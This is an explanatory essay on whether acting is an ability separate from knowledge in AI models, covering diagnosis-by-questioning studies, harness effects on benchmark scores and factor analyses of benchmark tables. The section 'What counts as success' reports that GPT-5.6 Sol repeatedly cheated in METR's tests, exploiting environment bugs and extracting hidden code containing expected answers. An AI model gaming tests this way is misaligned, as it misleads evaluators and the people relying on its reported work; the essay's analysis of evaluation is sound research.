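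Choosing a single tool involves neither a series of actions nor recovery from error. Long, Bao and Wei (2026), in *Strong Reasoning Isn't Enough*, tested a longer task, medical diagnosis. They tested ten models on 1,000 cases from five sources, including examination questions, reports of rare diseases and hospital records. In one version, the model read the whole case and made a diagnosis. In the other, it had up to 16 turns, and could use each one to question a simulated patient, order tests or give a diagnosis. They also measured coverage, the share of the relevant facts that the model uncovered.

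Having to collect the facts lowered the rate of correct diagnoses by about 20 percentage points on average. The table gives percentages for six of the models, averaged over the five sources.

| Model | Correct with all facts given | Facts uncovered by questioning | Correct after questioning |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 81.0 | 43.9 | 56.8 |
| GPT-5-mini | 74.9 | 39.8 | 40.7 |
| GLM-4.6 | 67.2 | 45.0 | 45.5 |
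| Qwen2.5-7B | 36.5 | 50.1 | 22.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 35.9 | 53.0 | 26.5 |
| Meditron3-8B | 37.9 | 29.7 | 12.9 |

GPT-5 was the best at diagnosis, but two much smaller models uncovered more facts. GPT-5-mini beat GLM-4.6 when both could read the whole case but lost when both had to ask for information. The last two rows compare Llama-3.1-8B with Meditron3-8B, a version of it that was trained further on clinical data. The two did about equally well when given all the facts, but when they had to find the facts themselves, Meditron found far fewer and made half as many correct diagnoses.

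Low coverage doesn't necessarily mean that a model is bad at asking questions, since a strong model may need fewer facts or may stop too soon. Long and colleagues put GPT-5-mini in a loop where it checked its diagnosis against the evidence and sought any that was missing. Its coverage rose from 39.8 to 56.4 percent and its success rate from 40.7 to 51.5 percent, so it was evidently able to ask more than it had without the loop.

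In another trial, Qwen2.5-7B asked the questions while GPT-5-mini diagnosed and checked. This pair had a success rate of 58.2 percent, better than either model alone in the same loop. With the roles reversed, the rate was 27.1 percent. However, Qwen's questioning depended partly on GPT-5-mini, whose checks indicated what to look for. Qwen uncovered much less when it checked its own work.

The drop of 20 points probably overstates the knowing-doing gap. The simulated patient revealed at most two facts per reply, and the hospital cases contained about 43 on average, including test results, so even a perfect doctor might not have uncovered everything. Choosing a question also takes knowledge. A model that has never learned that a disease causes night sweats will not ask about them, and the test would count this as a failure to gather evidence. Still, two models with apparently equal medical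 knowledge differed widely in what they found out, which a test that supplied all the facts would not have shown.

### The model and its harness

The checking loop that improved GPT-5-mini was part of its harness, and harnesses can change scores much more. In September 2026, ARC Prize reported that GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's new flagship model, scored 62.7 percent on ARC-AGI-3 in ARC Prize's Standard harness and 99.9 percent in the Provider Adapter harness.

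The Standard harness carries forward only the notes Astra writes. The Provider Adapter also preserves Astra's hidden reasoning from one request to the next, and condenses the conversation when it becomes too long. The two headline scores come from different reasoning-effort settings, but the gap remains when the setting is the same.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
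| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

A researcher who used only the Standard harness would conclude that acting well in these games takes a great deal of reasoning, but with the Provider Adapter they would find that the amount of reasoning hardly matters. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* explains that many news reports also overlooked the effect of the harness when they compared Astra's 99.9 percent with 7.8 percent for an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol. Sol's score came from the Standard harness, in which Astra had scored 62.7 percent.

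OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had described the mechanism in July. The official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move, so Sol had to work out the game afresh each time. It also dropped the oldest messages once the record exceeded 175,000 characters. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised the record instead of dropping old messages, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 percent. OpenAI had an interest in a higher score, but ARC Prize's own results for Astra support the finding.

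ARC Prize now reports results from both harnesses, reasoning that the Standard harness compares models under equal conditions and the Provider Adapter shows what a model can do with the features its developer built for it. Neither is a neutral test of the ability to act, because the Standard harness also requires the model to decide what to write down for later, and the Provider Adapter removes that requirement. Someone who considers good note-taking part of acting should prefer the Standard harness, while someone who treats memory as a separate faculty, as Burnell and colleagues do, has a reason to prefer the Provider Adapter.

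Large score gaps also appear outside games. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) cites drops from 68 to 34 percent for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and from 46 to 12 percent for GPT-5 when only the harness changed. Some gaps of this kind have little to do with acting. *What Does a Harness Buy?* (2026) mentions a harness that scored 19.1 percent with a minimal connection to the benchmark and 73.4 percent with a full one.

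The study by Ríos-García and colleagues appears to contradict all this, because the harness made almost no difference. They tested three models (GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-OSS-120B) in two harnesses on tasks from eight scientific domains, and estimated in two stages what each model's success depended on.

In the first stage, the models answered questions about the facts and inferences that each domain's tasks required. From the answers, Ríos-García and colleagues estimated each model's knowledge and reasoning ability using item response theory, a method from educational testing. They modeled the probability of a correct answer as σ(*a*(*θ* − *b*)), where *θ* is the model's ability, *b* is the question's difficulty, *a* is how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones, and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. If *a* is 1, a model whose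 ability equals the difficulty has a 50 percent chance of answering correctly, and a model one unit above it has a 73 percent chance. Because the ability estimate accounts for difficulty, easy questions don't inflate it as they would a plain percentage score.

In the second stage, a statistical model predicted the agents' success on the actual tasks from these two abilities, the domain, the breadth of the task, the harness and the amount of detail in the tool descriptions. Reasoning ability accounted for 41.4 percent of the variation the model explained, the combination of domain and breadth for 30.1 percent, and the harness for 1.5 percent.

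Both findings can be true because a factor's share of the variation depends on what the researchers chose to vary. In an invented example, three models average 30, 50 and 70 percent, and each scores two points above its average in one harness and two below it in the other. The variance (the average squared distance from the mean) is about 267 between models and 4 between harnesses, so the harness accounts for 1.5 percent of the total. If the harnesses instead moved the same models' scores by 18 points in either direction, which is about the size of the gap for Astra at maximum effort, the variance between harnesses would be 324 and their share would rise to 55 percent.

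The harnesses that Ríos-García and colleagues compared were similar. In one, the model wrote its reasoning and actions as continuous text, and in the other, it called tools in a fixed format. Both added every result to the record that the model saw. The comparison therefore shows that the format of actions hardly matters, but it doesn't test what happens when the harness changes the model's memory. *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (2026), a wider comparison, partly supports their finding. Across many benchmarks, the gap between the best and worst models was 5.2 times the gap between the best and worst harnesses.

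Their result bears on AQ in another way, since answers to questions went a long way towards predicting success in action. That favours the compound view, but only weakly. With just three models, the one that reasons best may also be the best at something that no question measured, and the statistics would credit reasoning with both. (The paper's abstract assigns the 41.4 percent to the "base model", which is the safer reading.)

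### What counts as success

A scoring rule can change a measured ability even when the model and the harness stay the same. METR, an organisation that evaluates advanced AI systems, measures a model's 50% time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, that the model completes half the time. In June 2026, METR tried to estimate it for GPT-5.6 Sol (METR, 2026). The test had over 100 coding tasks that take people from a few minutes to a day, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*.

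Sol repeatedly cheated, which METR defines as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task forbids. In one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR calculated the time horizon in three ways.

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
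| Leave those attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | None given |

The largest estimate is about 24 times the smallest, and METR does not consider any of them robust. METR usually counts cheating as failure, which puts Sol about level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos, according to Transformer. A more lenient rule for every model would probably help Sol most, because METR detected more cheating by Sol than by any other public model it had tested in the same harness.

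Each rule measures something slightly different. Action capability means reaching a goal, so someone has to decide whose goal counts. An agent that copies a hidden answer gets a high score without doing what the task's author wanted. An employer who wants honest work can reasonably count the attempt as a failure, but that doesn't show that Sol was unable to do the task honestly, and finding the hidden code may itself have taken considerable skill at acting. Leaving such attempts out left METR with no data on several of the long tasks that mattered most. To isolate ability, it would be best to close the loophole and run the task again. METR adds that the wording of the instructions can affect how often a model cheats, so part of the measured difference in "ability" may come from the prompt.

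### A checklist for a fair test

A researcher who wants to isolate action can check a test against these conditions before reading anything into the scores.

- The model answers questions about the same problems that it has to act on, in a separate session, and the researcher compares the results problem by problem.
- There are at least two environments, with tests of both knowledge and action in each.
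- Something goes wrong or changes during the task, nobody points it out, and an agent that ignores it fails.
- Every model runs in the same published harnesses, at least two of which differ in what they let the model remember. *MedicalHarness* (2026) shows how to split the variation in scores between the model, the harness, the fit between the two, and chance.
- The researcher repeats each run with nothing changed. In *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026), a new harness moved GPT-4o's score by 4 tasks out of 15, but chance alone could account for about 2.
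- The rules for partial success and for cheating are fixed in advance, and the researcher checks whether another reasonable rule changes the ranking. In *Harness-Bench* (2026), which ran ten models in seven harnesses, weaker models were more sensitive to the harness under a lenient pass mark, and that pattern disappeared when only full marks counted.

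## Look for an action factor in benchmark scores

Developers and testing organisations have published thousands of benchmark scores, some for knowledge and some for action. If acting is a separate ability, models that repair programs well should also tend to rebook flights better than their exam results would suggest. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, traces the search for such patterns to 1904, when the psychologist Charles Spearman noticed that people who did well on one mental test tended to do well on others. Spearman proposed that a single hidden factor influenced all the scores. An action factor would raise scores on agentic benchmarks but not on knowledge benchmarks.

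### From a table of scores to components

The analysis starts with a table that has a row for each model and a column for each test. A score of 60% may be poor on one test and a record on another, so the researcher first puts all the tests on one scale. To do this, the researcher subtracts the test's average from each score and divides by the standard deviation, which is the typical distance from the average. A rescaled score of 1 on any test is then one standard deviation better than the average model.

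The next step is to correlate every pair of tests. The correlation between two tests is the product of a model's rescaled scores on them, averaged over all models. The results form a square table with a row and a column for each test, and 1s on the diagonal, where each test is paired with itself.

A principal component is a weighted sum of the rescaled scores. The squares of the weights must add up to 1, because otherwise bigger weights could always make the sum vary more. The first component is the weighted sum that varies most from model to model under this rule. Each later component is the one that varies most among those uncorrelated with all the earlier components, and there are as many components as tests. The size of a component, called its eigenvalue, is the variance of its sum. Each rescaled test has a variance of 1, so the sizes add up to the number of tests. With six tests, a component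 of size 3 accounts for half of the total variance.

When every weight in the first component is positive, models that do well on one test tend to do well on the others, and researchers call that component a general factor.

### A second ability that takes up a tenth of the variation

Suppose many models have taken three knowledge tests and three action tests. Scores on any two tests of the same kind correlate at 0.85, and scores on any knowledge test and any action test correlate at 0.70.

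The components can be found by hand. The variance of the sum of the rescaled scores is the total of all the entries in the correlation table. The six 1s, twelve entries of 0.85 and eighteen of 0.70 add up to 28.8. The squared weights must add up to 1, so each test gets a weight of 1/√6, or about 0.41, which divides the total by six and gives a size of 4.8. Making the weights of the knowledge tests negative changes the sign of the eighteen 0.70 entries, so the total drops to 3.6 and the size is 0.6. The remaining components only compare tests of the same kind, and each has a size of 1 − 0.85, or 0.15.

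| Component | Weights | Size | Share of variation |
|---|---|---|---|
| General | +0.41 for all six tests | 4.8 | 80% |
| Contrast | +0.41 for action, −0.41 for knowledge | 0.6 | 10% |
| Four others | Compare tests of the same kind | 0.15 each | 2.5% each |

A model that is one standard deviation above average on the knowledge tests and average on the action tests scores 1.22 on the general component and −1.22 on the contrast. A model with the opposite strengths gets the same score on the general component but +1.22 on the contrast.

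A tenth of the variation is enough to matter a good deal to someone choosing a model to run errands. When the three knowledge scores and the three action scores are averaged separately, the two averages correlate at 0.78. Squaring that correlation shows that the knowledge average accounts for about 60 percent of the variation in the action average, which leaves about 40 percent unaccounted for.

A common rule is to keep only components with a size above 1, because a smaller component varies less than a single test. Following the rule in this example means discarding the contrast and concluding that the models have one ability. With correlations of 0.85 within each group, the correlation across groups would have to fall below 0.57 for the contrast to have a size above 1.

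Principal components also mix the variation that tests share with the variation peculiar to each test. *From Benchmarks to Skills* (Maimon, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) explains that factor analysis models only the shared part. The paper writes the correlation table as *R* = *ΛΛ*ᵀ + *Ψ*, where the loadings in *Λ* measure how strongly each test depends on each factor, and *Ψ* holds the variation that belongs to one test alone. In effect, the researcher replaces each 1 on the diagonal of the table with the part of that test's variation that other tests share, which is 0.85 in the example. The sizes become 4.65 and 0.45, and the other four shrink to zero. Factor analysis therefore recovers exactly two factors, though the contrast still looks small.

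Different sets of loadings reproduce the same correlations, so more data would not settle how to describe those two factors. One description has a general ability plus a contrast between action and knowledge. Another has a knowledge ability and an action ability that correlate at 0.82 (0.70 divided by 0.85). Someone who believes in one general intelligence and someone who believes in AQ could use different descriptions and still agree on every number in the table. They would have a real disagreement only if one of them denied that there was a second dimension.

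### Checking a component against chance

Even random numbers produce components, and some are bigger than others by luck. Parallel analysis, which the psychologist John Horn introduced in 1965, measures how big. The researcher shuffles each column separately, so that every test keeps its scores but attaches them to the wrong models, and then extracts the components again. After many shuffles it is clear what sizes chance can produce, and the researcher keeps only the real components that are larger. (Random numbers in a table of the same shape serve the same purpose.)

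*AGC-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of creativity, has a table much like the invented one, with 83 models and six scores. Its first component has a size of 4.89 and accounts for 81.5 percent of the variation. In 95 percent of 1,000 random tables of the same shape, the first component was smaller than 1.53, so this general factor is clearly not due to chance.

The usual form of parallel analysis is much less helpful for deciding whether to keep a second component. In random data the six components have an average size of 1, so the second largest is normally above 1. In a real table with a first component of 4.89, the other five share only 1.11, so the second has almost no chance of exceeding its random counterpart. Parallel analysis would therefore discard the contrast in the invented example, just as the above-1 rule does.

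A fairer comparison is with simulated models that have only one general ability, of the same strength. If every pair of tests in the example correlated at 0.76, the average of its fifteen correlations, the general component would still be 4.8 and the other five would be about 0.24 each. By a rough calculation, in a table of 80 models the largest of those five would exceed 0.4 by chance about one time in twenty, so a contrast of 0.6 would stand out clearly. With 20 models, it would exceed about 0.6 equally often, so the same real ability would give a borderline result.

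Many published tables cover closer to 20 models than 80. Krakauer had complete scores for 19 models on five tests and found components of 4.50, 0.35, 0.10, 0.05 and 0.03. He kept only the first, following the above-1 rule. The 0.35 component separates GSM8K (school arithmetic problems) and HumanEval (writing short programs) from GPQA Diamond (graduate science questions) and MATH (competition problems). Krakauer calls the first pair an "execution" cluster, but neither test measures action capability, because the model writes an answer without having to adjust to results from an environment. The rule can also err by keeping too many components. When Krakauer analysed only four models from September 2024 onwards, on four tests, the second component was 1.88, well above the cutoff, though he accepts that four models can't confirm anything.

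### Early tables had almost no action in them

For years, researchers looked for factors in scores from tests that involved little acting. *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (Zeng and Papailiopoulos, 2026) summarises the early work. In 2023, Ryan Burnell and three co-authors analysed 29 models on 27 tasks from HELM, a large collection of language tests, and found three factors, which they named reasoning, comprehension and core language modelling. In 2024, David Ilić and Gilles Gignac analysed 591 models on 12 tests and found a dominant general factor. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* reports that the average correlation between tests was 0.56 in the 2023 data and 0.73 in the 2024 data.

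Maimon and colleagues analysed the scores of 60 models on 44 tasks, and kept eight factors by combining the above-1 rule with a target of 85 percent of the variation. The factors include long-document comprehension, instruction following, and social and ethical judgment. They found no action factor, but their tasks, such as summarising a news story, answering a medical question and continuing a dialogue, don't require action. These studies are good evidence that scores on language tests rise together.

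### Epoch AI finds "Claudiness"

Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* is the best-known search for an action factor in a table that included action tests. Epoch, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, had already combined 39 benchmarks into one number per model, the Epoch Capabilities Index. For each benchmark, Epoch fits an S-shaped curve that predicts a model's score from its index value. The predictions matched the real scores well, which suggested that one dimension described most of the data. Epoch used principal component analysis to see what that dimension left out.

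Epoch kept only benchmarks created in 2023 or later and models with at least eight scores. If a model had been run at several reasoning-effort settings, Epoch used its best score on each benchmark. It then applied the logit transform, log(*p*/(1 − *p*)), which stretches the scale near 0 and 100 percent, so that a rise from 90 to 93 percent counts about as much as one from 50 to 60. Finally, it estimated each missing score from the five most similar models, giving more weight to the closest. Much of the table was estimated this way, since the published weights cover 18 benchmarks and a model with only eight scores must have had at least ten filled in.

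The first component captured about half the variation, and all its weights were positive. The twelve largest weights, which made up 80 percent of the total, were similar in size.

| Kind of test | Benchmarks, with their weights in the first component |
|---|---|
| Science questions | GPQA Diamond (0.30) |
| Programming and design | Aider polyglot (0.29), WeirdML (0.26), CadEval (0.24) |
| Mathematics | OTIS Mock AIME (0.28), FrontierMath Tiers 1–3 (0.25), FrontierMath Tier 4 (0.19) |
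| Other questions | LiveBench (0.27), SimpleBench (0.27) |
| Agentic tasks | Balrog (0.27), SWE-bench Verified (0.23), GSO-Bench (0.22) |

This is a general factor, and some of the benchmarks in it already test action. Agents repair real software in SWE-bench Verified, make software run faster in GSO-Bench, and play games in Balrog. The weights of these benchmarks are similar to those of graduate science questions and competition mathematics.

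In a parallel analysis, the second component was borderline significant and the rest were within the range of noise. Seven benchmarks account for over 80 percent of the second component's weight.

| Benchmark | What it tests | Weight in second component |
|---|---|---|
| The Agent Company | Office tasks in a simulated firm | +0.42 |
| OSUniverse | Using a desktop computer | +0.37 |
| OSWorld | Using a desktop computer | +0.35 |
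| Factorio Learning Environment | Building factories in a video game | +0.33 |
| VideoMME | Questions about videos | −0.35 |
| VPCT | Predicting where a ball will fall | −0.28 |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | Research-level mathematics | −0.26 |

The four benchmarks with positive weights are all agentic, and the three with negative weights all test question answering. At first sight, this matches the contrast in the invented example. Epoch's analyst described it as something like "good at agentic tasks, but bad at vision… and also bad at math?" A colleague who saw the same weights identified the pattern as Claude, Anthropic's family of models. The five models with the highest scores on the component were two versions of Claude Sonnet 3.5, Sonnet 3.7, Sonnet 4 and Opus 4, all Claudes. The five lowest were GPT-5, GPT-4o-mini, two versions of GPT-4o, and o4-mini, all made by OpenAI. GPT-5 is far stronger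 overall than GPT-4o-mini, so a low score reflects a model's profile, not its overall strength.

The component could be both an action factor and a Claude factor, because Anthropic might have built models that are unusually good at acting. Epoch AI leans toward this view. It notes that the component fits Anthropic's public emphasis on agentic coding, and takes it as slight evidence that developers have to work to develop each ability separately. But the weights fit this explanation imperfectly, because SWE-bench Verified and GSO-Bench, the obvious tests of agentic coding, are not among the seven benchmarks that dominate the component. The action benchmarks among those seven involve office work, desktop use and a factory game.

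The negative weights cause more trouble, because a model can score high by being bad at video, falling balls and mathematics, without being good at acting. A model that is average on the four agentic benchmarks and one standard deviation below average on the other three scores 0.35 + 0.28 + 0.26 = 0.89. A model that is one standard deviation above average on The Agent Company and OSUniverse, and average on everything else, scores only 0.79. The component mixes skill at some kinds of action with weakness elsewhere, and with ten models from two companies at its extremes, the scores are not enough to tell which it mainly reflects.

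The profile has also changed a little. Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026) compares Claude models' scores on software engineering and mathematics indices with their scores on the general index. In May 2026 the models still did better at software engineering than their general index would suggest, as they had in most generations. They did worse at mathematics, but in Opus 4.6 and 4.7 that gap had shrunk to within one point. If Anthropic can close the gap in mathematics and keep its lead in software, then a model can act well without being weak at mathematics, and a component that links the two traits describes only a period in Claude's development.

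### How far apart are different kinds of test?

Epoch AI has also published the correlations between benchmarks, which can be read without interpreting weights. These are rank correlations, which compare the order of the models on two tests and ignore the gaps between their scores. The median correlation was 0.73. According to Epoch's summary, the median was 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category and 0.68 for benchmarks in different ones, but its analysis notes reverse these two figures.

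These figures are close to the invented 0.85 and 0.70. Six tests in two groups of three, with correlations of 0.79 within groups and 0.68 between them, would have a general component of 4.62 and a contrast of 0.54, or 9 percent of the variation. Tests that differ moderately in kind should therefore produce a small second component, so its small size is only weak evidence against a second ability. Epoch also did not compare action tests as a group with the rest. Its categories are mathematics, coding, reasoning and "other", although some of the benchmarks do test action, including METR's time horizons.

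A new analysis could do better because the benchmark tables now include more tests of the ability to act. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) announced in July that Epoch had added nine benchmarks in one month, including some for agentic work and cybersecurity, and then another 13. Seven of the newest are used in the index.

### Larger tables with agentic tests

In *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026) ran a factor analysis on 156 models' scores on ten benchmarks, using data from the testing company Artificial Analysis. Two of the benchmarks are agentic: Terminal-Bench, where agents carry out tasks through a command line, and τ-bench, where they talk to users and use tools. Using parallel analysis to decide how many factors to keep, the researchers kept one, which accounted for 75 percent of the variation.

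| Benchmark | Loading on the single factor | Variation outside the factor |
|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | 0.943 | 11% |
| LiveCodeBench | 0.926 | 14% |
| SciCode | 0.922 | 15% |
| AA-LCR | 0.875 | 23% |
| AIME 2025 | 0.870 | 24% |
| IFBench | 0.861 | 26% |
| Terminal-Bench | 0.834 | 30% |
| MMLU-Pro | 0.825 | 32% |
| τ-bench | 0.818 | 33% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 0.768 | 41% |

The loadings count against a large action factor. Those of the agentic benchmarks are in the lower half of the list, but so are those of MMLU-Pro and Humanity's Last Exam, which consist of exam questions. If action were very different from knowledge, Terminal-Bench and τ-bench should have loaded differently from the exams.

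This result does not rule out a smaller action factor. The square of a test's loading is the share of its variation that the general factor accounts for, so about 30 percent of the variation on Terminal-Bench and 33 percent on τ-bench is left unexplained. An action factor would make those unexplained parts correlate. If the two tests had only the general factor in common, their correlation would be 0.834 × 0.818, or 0.68. A correlation clearly above that would point to something else they share, but the loadings alone don't show whether it is higher. An action factor would also be hard to detect here, because only two of the ten tests are agentic and parallel analysis tends to miss second factors when the first is this large.

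Zeng and Papailiopoulos chose the number of dimensions in a way that avoids that difficulty. They collected 2,604 public scores for 84 models on 133 benchmarks, with many of the scores from agentic tasks and tool use. They hid some scores and tried to recover them from the rest, describing each model with one number, then two, then three and so on. The errors were smallest with two numbers per model. In the largest sets of models and benchmarks with no missing scores, two factors accounted for over 90 percent of the variation.

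So a second dimension helps predict scores that were not used to find it, which is a stricter standard than being larger than chance. But this dimension may not measure an ability to act. It could just as well separate models that are strong in mathematics from those strong in general knowledge, or older models from newer ones. Zeng and Papailiopoulos also warn that public scores come from different harnesses and reasoning settings.

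The most direct claim of an action factor comes from *APTBench* (2025). It compared models' scores on general benchmarks, such as MMLU (a broad knowledge exam), with their scores on agent benchmarks, and found that the general scores predicted the agent scores poorly. A few models, however, did well on every kind of agent benchmark, which *APTBench* takes to suggest a universal "agentic ability". Kimi-K2 and GLM-4.5, for example, were in the top tier on SWE-bench Verified.

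An action factor would produce that pattern, but so could two more mundane causes. The general scores had bunched together near the top, as the authors suggest, and a test on which every model does well can't predict much. The models that did well on every agent benchmark might have had more general ability than MMLU could still measure. The comparison also used base models, which have not yet had their final training, for the general benchmarks and the finished versions for the agent benchmarks, so differences in final training could have weakened the link. Giving the same finished models harder knowledge tests would show whether general scores still predict agent scores poorly.

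### Four axes and four clusters

In August 2026, researchers rebuilt Epoch's index to give each model four abilities instead of one. They used item response theory, which Ríos-García and colleagues had used to estimate ability separately from difficulty. Each benchmark has four non-negative weights, which set how much each ability counts. To calculate a model's expected score on a benchmark, the researchers multiplied each ability by its weight, added the results, subtracted the benchmark's difficulty and converted the total into a score. The method is Bayesian, meaning that it starts from stated assumptions and produces a range of plausible values for each ability. The researchers named each ability after the benchmarks that depended most purely on it.

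| Axis | Benchmarks that define it |
|---|---|
| Fluid Intelligence | ARC-AGI, ARC-AGI-2 and VPCT, all puzzles |
| Scientific Knowledge and Reasoning | Chemistry and biology questions, FrontierMath |
| Agentic Capabilities | GBAEval, the Remote Labor Index, SWE-Bench Pro |
| Legacy QA | Older question-and-answer tests such as BoolQ |

One of the four axes is action, the clearest candidate for an action factor in any of these analyses. The researchers named it only after seeing which benchmarks belonged to it.

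How much confidence the agentic axis deserves depends on how firmly the data determine the axes. Only 6 percent of the cells in the table have a score, and repeated runs at first produced two different sets of axes. The runs agreed only after the researchers added two assumptions. The first was that more expert groups of people do at least as well as less expert ones on every ability, since the table included human test-takers, and the second was that a new release in a model family probably improves on the one before. Neither assumption concerns action, so the researchers did not build in the agentic axis. But with three axes and the same assumptions, the runs still disagreed, so the choice of four matters.

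Four axes predicted left-out scores far better than one, but much of that improvement may be unrelated to acting. People find the visual puzzles easy and the graduate science hard, while the reverse is true for many models, so no single scale can fit both. A fairer test for AQ would exclude the human scores, remove only the agentic axis, and measure how much worse the predictions for agentic benchmarks became.

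The four-axis version also adds abilities together, so a strong one can make up for a weak one. That doesn't hold for an errand that needs planning, memory and self-monitoring all at once. The researchers tried a version in which a benchmark requires all its abilities together, but the calculation did not converge.

Another analysis of Epoch's data from 2026 sorted benchmarks into groups without assuming any abilities in advance. It measured the distance between two benchmarks as the average difference between their rescaled scores, across all the models that had taken both. The analysis started with 577 models and 50 benchmarks, kept the 27 benchmarks that had enough models in common, and applied three standard clustering methods. Four clusters gave the cleanest separation.

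One cluster includes several tests that seem to involve acting: multi-step tasks across several tools, economically useful office work, website building, Terminal-Bench and SWE-bench Verified. But it also includes chess puzzles, in which the model only has to name the best move. The author guessed that these tests all require reasoning over many steps, which would make the cluster closer to planning than to adjusting to results.

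Three other action tests, METR's time horizons, GSO-Bench and a version of SWE-bench that gives the agent only a command line, landed in a different, mixed cluster with FrontierMath, Humanity's Last Exam and the ARC puzzles. The method does not remove the general factor before it measures distances, so two tests can be neighbours only because both track general ability closely. An early attempt, which filled in missing scores with averages, grouped the benchmarks largely by release date. The final version avoids that fault, but it puts chess puzzles with office work and separates two versions of the same software test, so its clusters do not match the distinction between acting and knowing.

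## Rule out false factors

The best candidates so far for an action factor are the agentic axis of the four-ability index and the component that a member of Epoch AI's staff recognised as Claude. Both come from tables of scores, which also depend on each model's release date, developer and size, and on how finely researchers divided the tests. These influences can create a factor with no separate ability behind it, or hide a separate ability that exists.

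| Influence | Usual effect | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Release date | Hides separate abilities | Compare models of the same age |
| Mixed periods | Either | Analyse equal periods separately, with enough models in each |
| Model size | Hides separate abilities | Estimate the effect of size separately |
| Maker | Creates a false factor | Look for the same pattern within each company |
| Working style | Creates a false factor | Check the factor against success |
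| Level of detail | Either | Analyse single questions as well as averages |
| Noise | Either | Repeat runs and test the factor on new data |

### Release date

Newer models tend to be better at everything, so scores can rise together even if the abilities behind them are unrelated. A partial correlation measures how closely two scores agree after removing the influence of a third quantity. For a knowledge score *k*, an action score *a* and release date *t*, it is

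(*r*ₖₐ − *r*ₖₜ*r*ₐₜ) / √((1 − *r*ₖₜ²)(1 − *r*ₐₜ²)),

where each *r* is the ordinary correlation between the two quantities in its subscript.

Suppose the two scores correlate at 0.85, which looks like a single ability, and each correlates at 0.90 with date. If date were all they had in common, they would correlate at 0.90 × 0.90, or 0.81. The partial correlation is the excess over that, 0.04, divided by 1 − 0.81, or 0.19, which gives about 0.21. Among models of the same age, knowing one score would hardly help predict the other.

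The same correction can reveal a second factor. In the invented table of three knowledge tests and three action tests, the contrast between action and knowledge accounted for 10 percent of the variation. If every test correlates at 0.80 with date, the correction lowers the correlations from 0.85 to 0.58 between tests of the same kind and from 0.70 to 0.17 between tests of different kinds. The contrast's share then rises to 28 percent, and its size rises from 0.6 to 1.67, so even the above-1 rule would keep it.

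Krakauer corrected for release date in his data on 19 models and five tests. He fitted a straight line to each test's scores over time and kept only each model's distance from the line. Release date alone accounted for between 47 percent (on GSM8K) and 72 percent (on GPQA Diamond) of the variation in scores. After the correction, the first component fell from 90 to 77 percent of the variation, and the average correlation was 0.71. Krakauer compares that average with 0.82, which comes from a different set of eight tests. For these five tests, a first component of 90 percent implies an average of about 0.87 before the correction, so the drop was larger than his comparison suggests. Still, all ten correlations stayed positive, and the second component was still no larger than chance could produce. Release date therefore explains only part of the general factor. None of the five tests is agentic,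 so this result doesn't show how the correction would affect action scores.

Correcting for release date removes some real improvement, since newer models do better partly because they are more capable. A straight-line correction also misses sudden changes, such as a new training method that improves only agents.

Differences in date can even create a factor. *BenchScope* (Sha and Zhao, 2026) analysed the results of 134 agents on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of software repairs. The first component matched the agents' success rates almost exactly. The second separated agents from before 2025 from later ones, and could correctly order a pair with one of each 97 percent of the time. Sha and Zhao attribute this component to a change in how agents navigate large programs. That may be a real skill, but a researcher who named the component "navigation ability" without checking the dates might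 have mistaken a difference between older and newer agents for an ability.

### Mixed periods

Pooling models from several years assumes that the same factors explain the scores in every year. When Krakauer split his models by period, the first component on four tests accounted for 92 percent of the variation among models from March 2023 to March 2024, but only 64 percent among those from September 2024 onward, after models that reason at length before answering had arrived. He interprets the drop as a sign that developers had begun to specialise.

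The comparison is between eight models and four. By a rough calculation, four models with completely unrelated scores on four tests would give a first component of about 60 percent, so 64 percent is close to what pure chance would produce. (The second component's reported size of 1.88 is also too high for comparison with the others given here. On a scale where the sizes add up to the number of tests, it is about 1.4.)

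Krakauer's better evidence uses five tests and seven models in each of two periods. The first component's share of the variance falls from 92 percent in the period to March 2024 to 77 percent between April and September 2024. Krakauer argues that release dates can't explain the drop, because models within a period came out only months apart. But the earlier period lasted about a year and the later one six months, so the general improvement in models had more time to inflate the earlier figure. Neither of his comparisons includes agentic tests.

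Sha and Zhao do compare agents over time, using a measure called effective dimensionality. It is the square of the total size of all components divided by the sum of their squared sizes. It equals 1 if one component accounts for all the variation and *K* if *K* components share it equally. For the invented table, it is 36/23.5, or about 1.5. On SWE-bench Verified, it fell by 28 percent as the average success rate rose from 25 to 66 percent. This fall may not mean that agents became more alike, because a task that nearly every agent completes can't distinguish between them. When Sha and Zhao kept only the 70 tasks on which the spread of results had changed little, the trend disappeared.

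### Model size

Larger models, like newer ones, tend to do better on most tests. *AI Cartography* (Hardy, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) studied more than 4,000 models on the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of freely available models, and linked about 40 percent of the variation in scores to size. The leaderboard's six benchmarks test knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and following instructions, and none is agentic.

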